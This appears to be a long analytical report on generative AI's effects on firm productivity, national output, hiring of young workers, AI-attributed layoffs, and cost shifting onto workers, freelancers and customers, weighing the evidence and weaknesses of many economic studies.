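Surveys of executives rely on their judgement of what AI caused, which some researchers have avoided by running randomized trials. In *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report trials with millions of shoppers and products at a large online retailer that added AI to seven parts of its service. Sales rose by between 0% and 16.3%, depending on the use, mainly because a larger share of visitors bought something. The retailer kept its prices and other inputs the same, so the additional sales were a gain in its productivity.

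These trials are much better evidence that AI can raise a firm's revenue than that it raises the economy's output, because the extra sales may have come from rivals. The AI also helped customers directly, so the gains didn't depend on what workers did with saved time. The uses that produced no gain are a useful warning, because firms that publish their successes seldom mention such results.

The best causal study of firms across an economy is *AI adoption, productivity and employment* by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), which covers more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Simply comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be misleading, because productive firms are more likely to adopt it. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the European association of chambers of commerce, reports a positive association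 between AI use and labour productivity but does not claim that it is causal.

Aldasoro and colleagues instead predicted each European firm's AI use from AI use among similar American firms. A European firm's own productivity can't have caused its American counterparts to adopt AI, so this removes that source of bias. They estimate that AI raised labour productivity by 4%, with no fall in employment in the short run. The gains went mainly to medium-sized and large firms, and were larger where firms also invested in software, data or training.

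The method does not remove every source of bias. If an industry is doing well in both Europe and the United States for some other reason, its firms will have both more AI and higher productivity. Aldasoro and colleagues also attribute the gain to firms having more capital per worker, which raises output per worker without necessarily raising TFP. Still, the 4% gain is far larger than the 0.29% that executives reported, and it did not come from cutting staff, because employment did not fall. This is the strongest evidence here that AI can raise the output of ordinary firms.

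### The national figures

US output per hour has grown faster since generative AI arrived. In businesses outside farming, it rose by 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019 and by 2.16% a year from the end of 2022 to mid-2025. By mid-2025 it was about 1.9% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate, which is close to the 1.8% of their hours that workers said AI was saving them at the time.

The match is probably a coincidence, because a meaningful one would require all the saved time to have become output and nothing else to have changed. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, concludes that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues, who wrote it, think the recent increase mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still expect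 AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

The latest figures don't show a further speed-up in productivity growth. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years, even though workers were using AI for more of their time. On the J-curve argument, unrecorded investment in new processes could be hiding some growth. Even without that, an extra half point a year, the most that the reported time savings could add, would be hard to see in such a variable series.

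The AI boom also adds to output in ways that don't depend on how useful AI is to its customers. Carollo and colleagues describe a surge of investment in data centres and their equipment, and AI companies now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Building a data centre raises GDP this year whether or not the firms that rent it become more productive, so national growth figures can't show whether AI is saving its users money.

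SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* describes a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis in which productivity grew 2.7 percentage points faster for each additional percentage point of work hours that an industry saved with AI. The correlation was 0.32, and the bank warned against reading it as causal. Saving 1% of hours should raise output per hour by about 1%, so most of the 2.7 points must come from something else, such as fast-growing industries trying new tools sooner.

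The same problem affects the claim that productivity growth in three AI-heavy industries has risen from 2.2% to 5.0% a year. In the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, information services saved the most time of any industry, at 2.6% of its hours. If that share has since grown as fast as the national average, it would be about 4% by mid-2026. Even if all of that time became output, it would explain less than a year and a half of the extra 2.8 points of annual growth. AI could have helped in ways that workers don't count as saved time, such as better products. But an industry can also raise its output per hour by cutting staff after hiring too many, and the growth rate alone doesn't show which happened.

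## Whether employers are replacing workers

Economists studying payrolls, government records, job advertisements and household surveys have found no sign so far that AI has reduced employment across the whole economy. In the United States, however, employment among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen well behind that of others their age, mostly because firms are hiring fewer young people into those occupations. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI has caused. Some studies of firms that use AI find less hiring, while others find faster growth.

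### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most widely discussed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the GPT-4 gradings that Acemoglu also uses. They measured how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

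Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The two most exposed fifths now employ 89 young workers for every 100 in 2022, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would employ if they had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

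A gap of 19% does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs or failed to find one. For every 100 workers in this age range in November 2022, about 57 worked in the two most exposed groups and 43 in less exposed occupations. Those numbers are now about 51 and 47, so the total has fallen to 98. If employment had grown by 10% everywhere, the total would be 110, and as many as 12 jobs per 100 could therefore be missing. But some graduates who would have become programmers may have taken less exposed jobs instead, which widens the gap both by lowering employment in the most exposed groups and by raising it in the less exposed occupations. If that explains all the growth in less exposed jobs, only two jobs per 100 are missing.

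Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have adjusted by hiring fewer young people. The share of young workers leaving their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Base pay hardly differs between the groups, though the data leave out bonuses and stock.

The paper's most direct evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with one. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's score for requests to do a task. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for older workers. Requests for help were not associated with a decline among young workers, and were associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues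 suggest that AI is better at replacing what people learn from books and courses, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, than what they learn on the job.

Two other studies point to hiring. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found that firms using AI slowed their hiring of junior workers, and Tucker (2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries fell by 12.4% relative to others by mid-2025. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports both results. Tucker uses US government records, so the result does not depend on which firms buy payroll services from ADP. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger identify firms that use AI by looking for job advertisements that ask for AI skills, which is a rough guide because a firm can give everyone a chatbot without hiring a specialist.

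### Interest rates, older trends and education

The US central bank began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Firms hire less when borrowing is expensive, and people looking for their first job suffer most, so higher rates may explain some of the decline in young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity only changes the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software firms and consultancies. Their stronger argument is that the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall. Tucker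 attributes up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy.

A second objection is that the trend began before ChatGPT. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, boomed during the pandemic and by mid-2020 was about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the first 13 points of that fall only undid the boom, which was over by November 2022, and that the remaining 17 took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level, which the end of a temporary boom cannot explain.

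This reply shows that something else has been holding these occupations back, but not that it was AI. The relative decline was about 5 points a year from mid-2020 to November 2022 and continued at about the same rate afterward. If AI had taken over as the cause, the decline should have slowed once the boom had unwound, since few firms used AI in 2023, and then sped up as firms adopted it. A single slow-moving cause that began around 2020, such as remote work or disrupted schooling, would explain the steady pace more simply. But it would not so easily explain why the losses are greatest where people use AI to do tasks for them.

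Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the decline, from 18 to 9 points. In a second sample, the decline drops from 19 to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the smaller figures may be too low, because AI may hurt graduates by replacing what they learned at university. They treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range. They describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

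The ADP sample also has a higher share of large firms and exposed jobs than the economy as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey (95% interval from a fall of 5.5 to a rise of 1.1). In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the research, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes to the survey's population weights. The national gap is still probably smaller than 19%.

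### What happened where people adopted AI

An exposure score is the same for every employer, whether or not it uses AI. If AI is causing the fall in young workers' employment, the fall should be larger at employers that use it.

Denmark has the best records for checking whether employers are replacing workers. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, accounting, journalism and customer support. Statistics Denmark linked the workers' answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs. Workers who had taken up chatbots fared no differently in earnings or hours from those who had not. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release.

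Employment of young people in AI-exposed occupations fell in Denmark too. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at other workplaces, and hiring and departures did not differ between them. This seriously weakens the case that employers were already replacing junior staff with AI by 2024.

This evidence is weaker against the idea that employers are replacing workers now. The records stop in December 2024, before AI agents were common, and the American gap has widened since. The comparison is also between employers whose workers use AI more and employers whose workers use it less. Even where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work, though only 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged their use, bought a version for the firm and trained staff, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. An employer that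 expects AI to do junior work next year may also stop hiring juniors before it buys anything.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that about 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. The share was about 17% where employers promoted AI. Workers who took up chatbots were more likely to change occupations. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but too few people changed occupations to affect the average.

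American data on what firms spend give a much more positive result. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) studied 21,559 firms that use Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills. Ramp's records show when each firm began paying for AI and how much it spent. Revelio Labs, which builds employment histories from online professional profiles, supplied staff numbers. The third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee had 10.2% more staff over the next two years than they would otherwise have had, and 12% more entry-level staff. The other two-thirds showed no detectable change.

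In a representative US Census Bureau survey, 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026 (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). Most of these firms used it to help people with tasks, and only 2% had reduced employment. However, firms that had built AI into functions such as marketing or IT, or had invested in their operations to use it, were more likely to have shrinking workforces. Firms where individual workers used AI for writing or looking things up were not. This link is compatible with the 2% figure if firms shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled, which managers may not think of as cutting jobs. Only a minority of firms have built AI into many functions, so the 2% may be a poor guide to what will happen if more of them do.

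### Growing firms adopt first

Kharazian and colleagues found that firms that adopted AI were already larger, more technical and growing faster than the rest.

Suppose one firm's workforce is growing by 8% a year and another's by 2%. The first firm buys AI, needs fewer new staff, and its growth slows to 6%. Comparing the two afterwards shows the AI user growing 4 points faster, although AI reduced its hiring. Researchers can correct for this by comparing each firm with its own earlier growth, but the correction fails if firms buy AI just as they start to expand. For example, a start-up that has just raised money may recruit people and sign up for AI tools in the same month.

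Kharazian and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing firms that had adopted AI with firms that would adopt it later and spend at a similar rate. This is much better than a comparison with firms that never adopt, but it does not deal with the start-up, where the problem is when the firm adopts AI. The 10% figure is good evidence that heavy use of AI and growing employment can go together, but poor evidence that AI caused the growth.

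Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, avoided this problem by using the timing of large companies' contract reviews with GitHub. The companies had set their review schedules before GitHub Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023. A review brings together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who must approve a new tool, so firms with early reviews were more likely to adopt Copilot early. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. The review date has nothing to do with how fast a firm was growing, so differences in hiring between firms with early and late reviews should come from Copilot.

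The study covers 5,414 firms that employ 38% of American programmers. Firms that adopted Copilot because of their review hired 29% fewer technical staff a quarter, or about 39 people instead of 55. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval includes zero. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. Firms hired as many experienced software engineers as before but chose people with about 1.3 more years of experience. Departures did not rise. As a check, Raymond and Dillon found that review dates had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot went on sale, or on the hiring of accountants afterwards.

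Although imprecise, this is the strongest evidence that AI has reduced hiring, because it doesn't depend on which firms chose to adopt AI. It also fits the American payroll data, in which the losses fall on young people and come from reduced hiring. The workplace trials were a poor guide to employment here, since beginners usually gained most from AI in those trials but firms wanted fewer of them.

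The number of jobs is small, however. The average firm in the study has 8,000 employees, so 16 fewer hires a quarter is 0.2% of its staff. If departures stayed the same, the firm would be about 2.4% smaller after three years. Raymond and Dillon found no change in total technical staff in the first year. They also note that the people not hired may have found work at smaller firms, perhaps including some of the fast-growing ones in the Ramp study. The data stop in mid-2025 and cover a tool that mainly suggested code and answered questions about it.

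### Why the findings conflict

Raymond and Dillon's data suggest that simple comparisons of firms make AI look better for jobs than it is, while comparisons of occupations can make it look worse. Early adopters of Copilot had been hiring more than other firms before it existed. Technical hiring also slumped at firms that never adopted it, from 2.7% of staff a month in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Because programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI, comparing occupations can make this slump look like an effect of AI. Raymond and Dillon estimate that the wider slump accounts for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022.

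The studies also measure different things. Hiring changes long before total employment does, and a large change for people in their early twenties barely shows in an average over all ages. In the ADP data, workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the total.

| Study | Comparison | Data end | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | More and less exposed occupations, US | June 2026 | 19% gap at ages 22–25, no comparable gap for experienced workers | Other causes could affect the same occupations |
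| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers and workplaces with and without chatbots, Denmark | December 2024 | No effect on earnings, hours or hiring | Early tools, and many people in the comparison group used them too |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Earlier and later buyers of AI, US | February 2026 | Heavy users 10% larger, light users unchanged | Firms may buy AI when they are about to expand |
| Bonney and colleagues | Firms' own reports, US | January 2026 | 2% of users cut jobs | Unfilled vacancies may not count as cuts |
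| Raymond and Dillon | Firms with early and late contract reviews | June 2025 | Technical hiring down 29%, departures unchanged | Imprecise, and covers one tool at large firms |

Firms can also keep a job but change its tasks, which a comparison of occupations will miss. A programmer who now spends more time on design and less on writing code, for example, keeps the same occupation and the same exposure score. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to read 9.4 million American job advertisements and judge what share of the listed tasks AI could speed up. This share has been lower since late 2023. About 52% of the decline came from firms advertising fewer of the highly exposed jobs, and 39% came from firms rewriting the tasks within similar jobs. The analysis does not establish that AI caused these changes, and the share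 stopped rising in early 2022, before most employers could use the technology.

### What a finding of no effect can rule out

Several economists have used the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of households, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found no clear fall in employment in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones. This could mean that AI has had no effect, or that the survey is too small to detect one. Meng and Chen therefore ask how much displacement could have happened without the survey detecting it. They compare the survey results with a benchmark in which employers turn every hour that AI saves into lost jobs.

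Their main calculation repeats a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, and runs roughly as follows.

1. Workers in the more exposed occupations spend about 13 percentage points more of their working time using AI than workers in the comparison group.
2. Users say that each hour with AI saves them about 0.36 hours, so AI saves the exposed group an extra 4.6% of its working time (13% × 0.36).
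3. If employers had turned all of that time into job cuts, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by about 4.6% relative to the comparison group.
4. The survey's estimate for early 2022 to early 2026 is a relative rise of 1.3%, with a 95% interval from a fall of 5.0% to a rise of 7.6%.

A fall of 4.6% is inside the interval, so the survey does not rule it out. Meng and Chen divide the proportional fall in employment by the share of working time spent with AI. On this scale, the largest fall consistent with the survey is 0.39 (5.0% divided by 13%), and the full-conversion benchmark is 0.36. In a second comparison, based on work by the economist Bharat Chandar, the corresponding figures are 0.45 and 0.35.

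The margin in the first comparison is very small. One variant, which removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, excluded full conversion until Meng and Chen ran many more simulations to measure its uncertainty. It now gives 0.38. The calculation also depends on several assumptions, especially that time spent with AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure and that employers respond the same way in every occupation. Meng and Chen disclose that they chose some of the details after seeing the results.

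The result is not evidence of displacement. The survey's best estimate is still a small relative gain for exposed occupations, and the data fit no displacement at least as well as full conversion. Full conversion also seems unlikely because surveys suggest that workers keep some of the saved time for themselves. But the calculation does undermine the argument that AI cannot be eliminating jobs because nobody has found the losses in the household survey.

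The Danish data are more informative. Meng and Chen estimate from them that the loss of young people's jobs was equivalent to at most about a third of the time chatbots saved, if the additional users at workplaces that encouraged chatbots saved as much time as the average user. As long as older workers' jobs were unaffected, this means employers in Denmark had not turned all the saved time into job cuts by the end of 2024.

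American workers report that AI saves about 2.2% of all working hours. Even if employers turned all of that saving into job cuts, they would remove only about two jobs in every hundred, far short of the 10–20% unemployment that Amodei feared. But the 2.2% figure includes only the time that people save by using AI themselves, so it misses the savings when a company replaces a call centre with an AI agent.

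### Low hiring and few layoffs in late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0% because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labour force has shrunk by a million in a year, and quotes one economist who sees the weak jobs figure as a sign that employers are running out of people to hire. There is little support for that view in wages, which rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%.

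Few people are losing their jobs. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of staff, and new claims for unemployment benefit have averaged 195,000 a week, the fewest on record. But firms aren't hiring many people either. They made 5.4 million hires in October, a rate of 3.4%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). Vacancies were at their highest since May 2024, with finance and professional services leading the increase, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). Both fields are among the most exposed to AI, so widespread replacement there seems unlikely, though vacancies don't always lead to hires.

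Some employers say they are cutting jobs because of AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 75,321 announced job cuts in November, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 28% of them to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and the firms citing AI now include insurers and makers of consumer goods as well as technology companies. From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), which uses the same data.

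That is about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of the layoffs American employers make. The comparison is rough because announcements and actual layoffs are different measures. The stated reasons are also not very reliable, since a company may prefer to tell investors that it is automating than that its sales are weak. Announced cuts for all reasons were 41% lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier.

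Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs expect hiring and layoffs to stay low for one more year before AI begins to displace more people. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers. He found that automation does little harm to employment while the economy is healthy and much more when it slows, as happened to routine jobs in earlier recessions. Goldman does not forecast a recession for 2027.

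The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg also cites, thinks managers will keep people on even when AI can do their work, because managers like having staff to supervise, want someone to share the blame when things go wrong, and dislike firing people. Even if he is right about managers in good times, Goldman's forecast could be right too, because falling sales would make it harder to afford staff whose work AI can do.

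Low layoffs in a growing economy are therefore weak evidence about which of them is right, and a recession might not settle the question either. Meng and Chen report that young workers in the occupations now most exposed to AI also lost ground around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before employers had generative AI.

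## Who pays the costs and who keeps the savings

A firm that replaces workers can raise its profits even if the economy produces no more, because part of its saving may come from extra work, lower pay or worse service for other people. This is called cost shifting, as when shoppers scan their own groceries. With AI, the losses may fall on people who lose well-paid jobs, freelancers, customers, or the staff who stay.

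### Replacing people who earn more than the market rate

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) explains how automation can be profitable without raising productivity. Some workers earn more than they could in any other job open to them, and economists call the difference a rent. Firms may pay it because of a union contract, because a licence limits who can do the work, or to give staff something to lose if they slack off. Higher pay for rare skills, or for dangerous or unpleasant work, isn't a rent.

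Suppose a call centre pays its staff $27 an hour, and they could earn $20 elsewhere. The firm saves money if it replaces them with a machine that does the same work for less than $27 an hour. But a replaced worker produces only $20 an hour in the next job, so the machine makes the economy richer only if it costs less than $20 an hour.

| Cost of the machine per hour of work | Firm saves | Worker loses | Economy gains |
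|---|---|---|---|
| $23 | $4 | $7 | –$3 |
| $20 | $7 | $7 | $0 |
| $19 | $8 | $7 | $1 |
| $10 | $17 | $7 | $10 |

With the $20 machine, $7 an hour passes from the worker to the firm and total factor productivity doesn't change. The firm would also buy the $23 machine, even though that would make the economy poorer. A 35% rent leaves much more room for this kind of automation than the employment taxes discussed earlier do.

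Firms save most by automating the jobs with the highest rents, meaning pay above the market rate, so they have a reason to start with those. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that getting rid of these jobs is inefficient. A firm that has to pay $27 an hour stops hiring when one more worker would add less than $27, so the economy already has too few of these jobs. Automating them moves people from work worth $27 an hour to work worth $20.

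### How much of the gain the United States lost

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this on US data from 1980 to 2016. They divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether people were born in the US. They estimated what share of each group's tasks machines had taken over. They based this on how far the labour share fell in industries that adopted robots, specialised machinery and software, and on how many routine jobs each group held in those industries. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15–20% of their tasks.

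No survey records rents, so Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for them in two ways. First, they compared wages within groups of similar people, where the lowest-paid presumably have no rents to lose and automation should hurt the better-paid more. For every 10 percentage points of tasks that a group lost, wages fell by about 16% among its lower-paid members and by 25–30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles, relative to groups that lost fewer tasks. Second, they identified high-rent jobs from pay differences between industries and occupations, from how much people's earnings fell after a layoff, and from how rarely people quit. Groups exposed to automation had moved out of those jobs.

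The jobs lost to automation are estimated to have paid about 35% more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Adjusting for differences in working conditions lowers one of the estimates from 37% to 28%.

- Cheaper production raised total factor productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 90% of that and left a gain of 0.3%. If the rent was only 20%, the loss cancelled 60%. If it was 50%, automation lowered productivity.
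- Average real wages rose by 0.5% because of automation. Without the loss of rents they would have risen by 4.5%.
- GDP rose by 14.4%, but consumption by less than 0.5%, because nearly all the extra output went into building machines.
- Automation accounts for 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups. Lost rents make up 10 of those 52 percentage points.

The headline range of 60–90% understates the uncertainty, because it reflects only uncertainty about the size of the rent. The estimate also assumes that machines cut the cost of a task by 30%, a figure that comes from industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to every industry because they have no comparable figures for other technologies. In the call-centre example, a 30% saving corresponds to the $19 machine, and the worker loses seven-eighths as much as the firm saves. With the $10 machine, the worker loses about two-fifths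 as much as the firm saves. If software saved much more than robots did, the United States lost a much smaller share of the gains.

The study covers a period before generative AI, but its logic could apply to office work, since the estimated rents were similar for workers with and without degrees. Acemoglu told Dizikes (2026), in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, that many managers might be happy to lose 1% of productivity if profits rose. Whether AI repeats the pattern depends mainly on its cost. If it costs almost as much as the people it replaces, most of the saving will come out of their pay. If it costs much less, most of the saving will be a real gain, though the workers will still lose their rents.

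### Freelancers

Freelancers find work in an open market, so they probably earn smaller rents than employees do. A firm that replaces them should therefore save roughly as much as the economy does. Freelancers are also the easiest workers to replace. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* points out that firms can let their contracts expire without paying severance, and usually hire them for well-defined tasks such as designing a logo or writing a blog post.

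Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used Ramp's payment records to follow thousands of firms from 2021 to 2025. The share of all spending that went to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

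Many things changed in those years, so Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with firms that had hardly used them. Among the quarter of firms that had relied on freelancers most, AI spending rose by about three cents for each dollar cut from freelance spending. Among the next quarter of firms, it rose by about 30 cents. Stevens thinks the true figure is somewhere in between.

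The three-cent figure may be a little low. The freelance share of spending at the most reliant firms fell by 15 percentage points relative to the least reliant, and their AI share rose by 0.8 points. That is about five cents more spent on AI for each dollar less spent on freelancers, which agrees better with Stevens's claim that AI saves firms 20 to 25 times what they spend on it.

If AI does the same work for three cents on the dollar, it saves far more than "so-so" automation would. But the records show what firms paid, not what they got for it. Suppose a firm stops paying a freelancer $1,000 for a batch of product descriptions and pays $30 for AI. If the AI does the job equally well without help, the firm saves $970. If an employee who costs $50 an hour spends ten hours writing prompts and correcting the results, the firm saves $470. If the descriptions are also worse and bring in $500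 less in sales, the firm is $30 worse off. All three cases would look the same in Ramp's data.

The comparison could also go wrong in other ways:

- Stevens sorted firms by how much they spent on freelancers in the second quarter of 2022. A firm that happened to have a big freelance project that spring would be in the top group, and its spending would have fallen afterwards without AI. Stevens reports that the top group was already spending less in early 2022 than in late 2021. This would exaggerate the freelance work that AI replaced, and make AI look cheaper than it is.
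- The data leave out payments to Google, Microsoft and other AI providers, and the cost of engineers and computing for AI that firms run themselves. This also makes AI look too cheap.
- Firms may have bought AI for something else. Across all the firms, AI's share of spending rose more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the money went on things that freelancers from these marketplaces had never done. This works the other way and makes AI look too expensive as a replacement.

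The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Earlier studies that Stevens reviews found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell by 20–50%, while demand for freelancers who could build chatbots or machine-learning software held steady or grew. A translator can't easily become a machine-learning engineer, so even if AI makes the economy richer, some freelancers will lose a lot of income.

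By Stevens's figures, AI companies receive only a small part of what freelancers lose. The buyers of freelance work keep the rest until competition forces them to cut prices, which passes the savings on to their customers.

### Customers

A company can also save money by taking up more of its customers' time or giving them worse service. Suppose a chatbot saves a company $4 a query, but one customer in four has to spend another half hour to get a refund. If customers value their time at $16 an hour, they lose an average of $2 a query, half of what the company saves. That loss wouldn't show up in the company's accounts, its cost per chat or the national statistics, though the company might notice more people contacting it again, as frustrated customers did in Alibaba's trial of an AI agent.

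Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is the best-known case of a firm that partly changed its mind. It stopped hiring for more than a year while it developed its AI, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in February 2025 that AI could already do every job people do. By May, according to Fortune (2025), he was saying that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, resulting in "lower quality". Klarna then began recruiting people for customer service again.

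Klarna did not go back to its old arrangements, however. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was still "AI-first" and, apart from hiring freelance service agents, was still not replacing employees who left. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which these agents log in from home under a setup similar to Uber's. Klarna hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents it used through outsourcing firms. Customers can reach a person again, but the new agents may have less secure work than the people they replace.

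Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot". The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, while staff said their workloads were rising. Their union took the dispute to a workplace tribunal, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The bank then admitted to Information Age that it had been wrong to say it no longer needed the jobs, and it gave the staff several options, including staying in their roles. The remaining staff had already taken on some of the extra work, but they had a union to challenge the bank's figures, while customers waiting on hold have no similar group to represent them.

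Similar reversals have happened outside customer service. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*, reports that Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI tools for quality control did worse than expected. Ford says AI is still an important part of its quality improvements. Analysts told Bussewitz that companies often overlook work that isn't in anyone's job description, such as calming an upset customer or knowing an undocumented procedure. This supports the idea that managers overestimate the savings because they underestimate what their staff do.

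Nobody knows how common such reversals are. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies roughly a third of the companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. It is much easier to express regret in a survey than to rehire people, and some of those who describe rehiring as a trend work for recruitment and staffing companies, which gain from rehiring. But companies don't always announce reversals.

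The number of reversals is also a poor measure of cost shifting. Klarna changed course because bad service threatened its own brand. A company whose customers can't easily leave doesn't have that reason to reverse, so the cases in which customers bear the whole cost may never make the news.

### Layoffs announced as due to AI

When firms blame AI for layoffs, they may mean at least two different things (University of Sydney, 2026). AI may have made staff so productive that the firm needs fewer of them, or the firm may be cutting staff to pay for AI. In March 2026, Meta was reportedly planning to lay off up to 20% of its workforce while committing $600 billion to data centres and recruiting AI researchers. In a case like that, workers lose their jobs to help pay for AI, not because it has taken over their work. They lose their wages now, and shareholders collect the returns if the investment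 succeeds.

If AI does the work of the people laid off, output can stay the same with fewer people. Otherwise, either the work goes undone or the remaining staff do more of it. Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) says companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down AI's part in layoffs.

Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, argues that such layoffs also make the remaining staff less productive. He and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor, along with financial reports and hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. He describes four findings in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026).

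1. Announcements of AI investment and of job cuts attributed to AI rose together. Some firms cut jobs before they invested, to free up money.
2. The average share-price reaction to the layoff announcements was close to zero, and for more than half of them it was negative or close to zero.
3. Employees' comments about AI were much more negative than their reviews in general.
4. Firms whose employees felt better about AI were more productive.

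In the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, Ma said that the research covers more than 3,200 firms, that employees' biggest complaint is about job security, and that managers' optimism about AI has no real correlation with productivity. He argues that layoffs make people afraid they will lose their own jobs if they learn to use AI, so the firm gets less out of the technology. For example, a clerk who finds a way to do her work in half the time might have little reason to tell a manager who has just laid off her colleagues.

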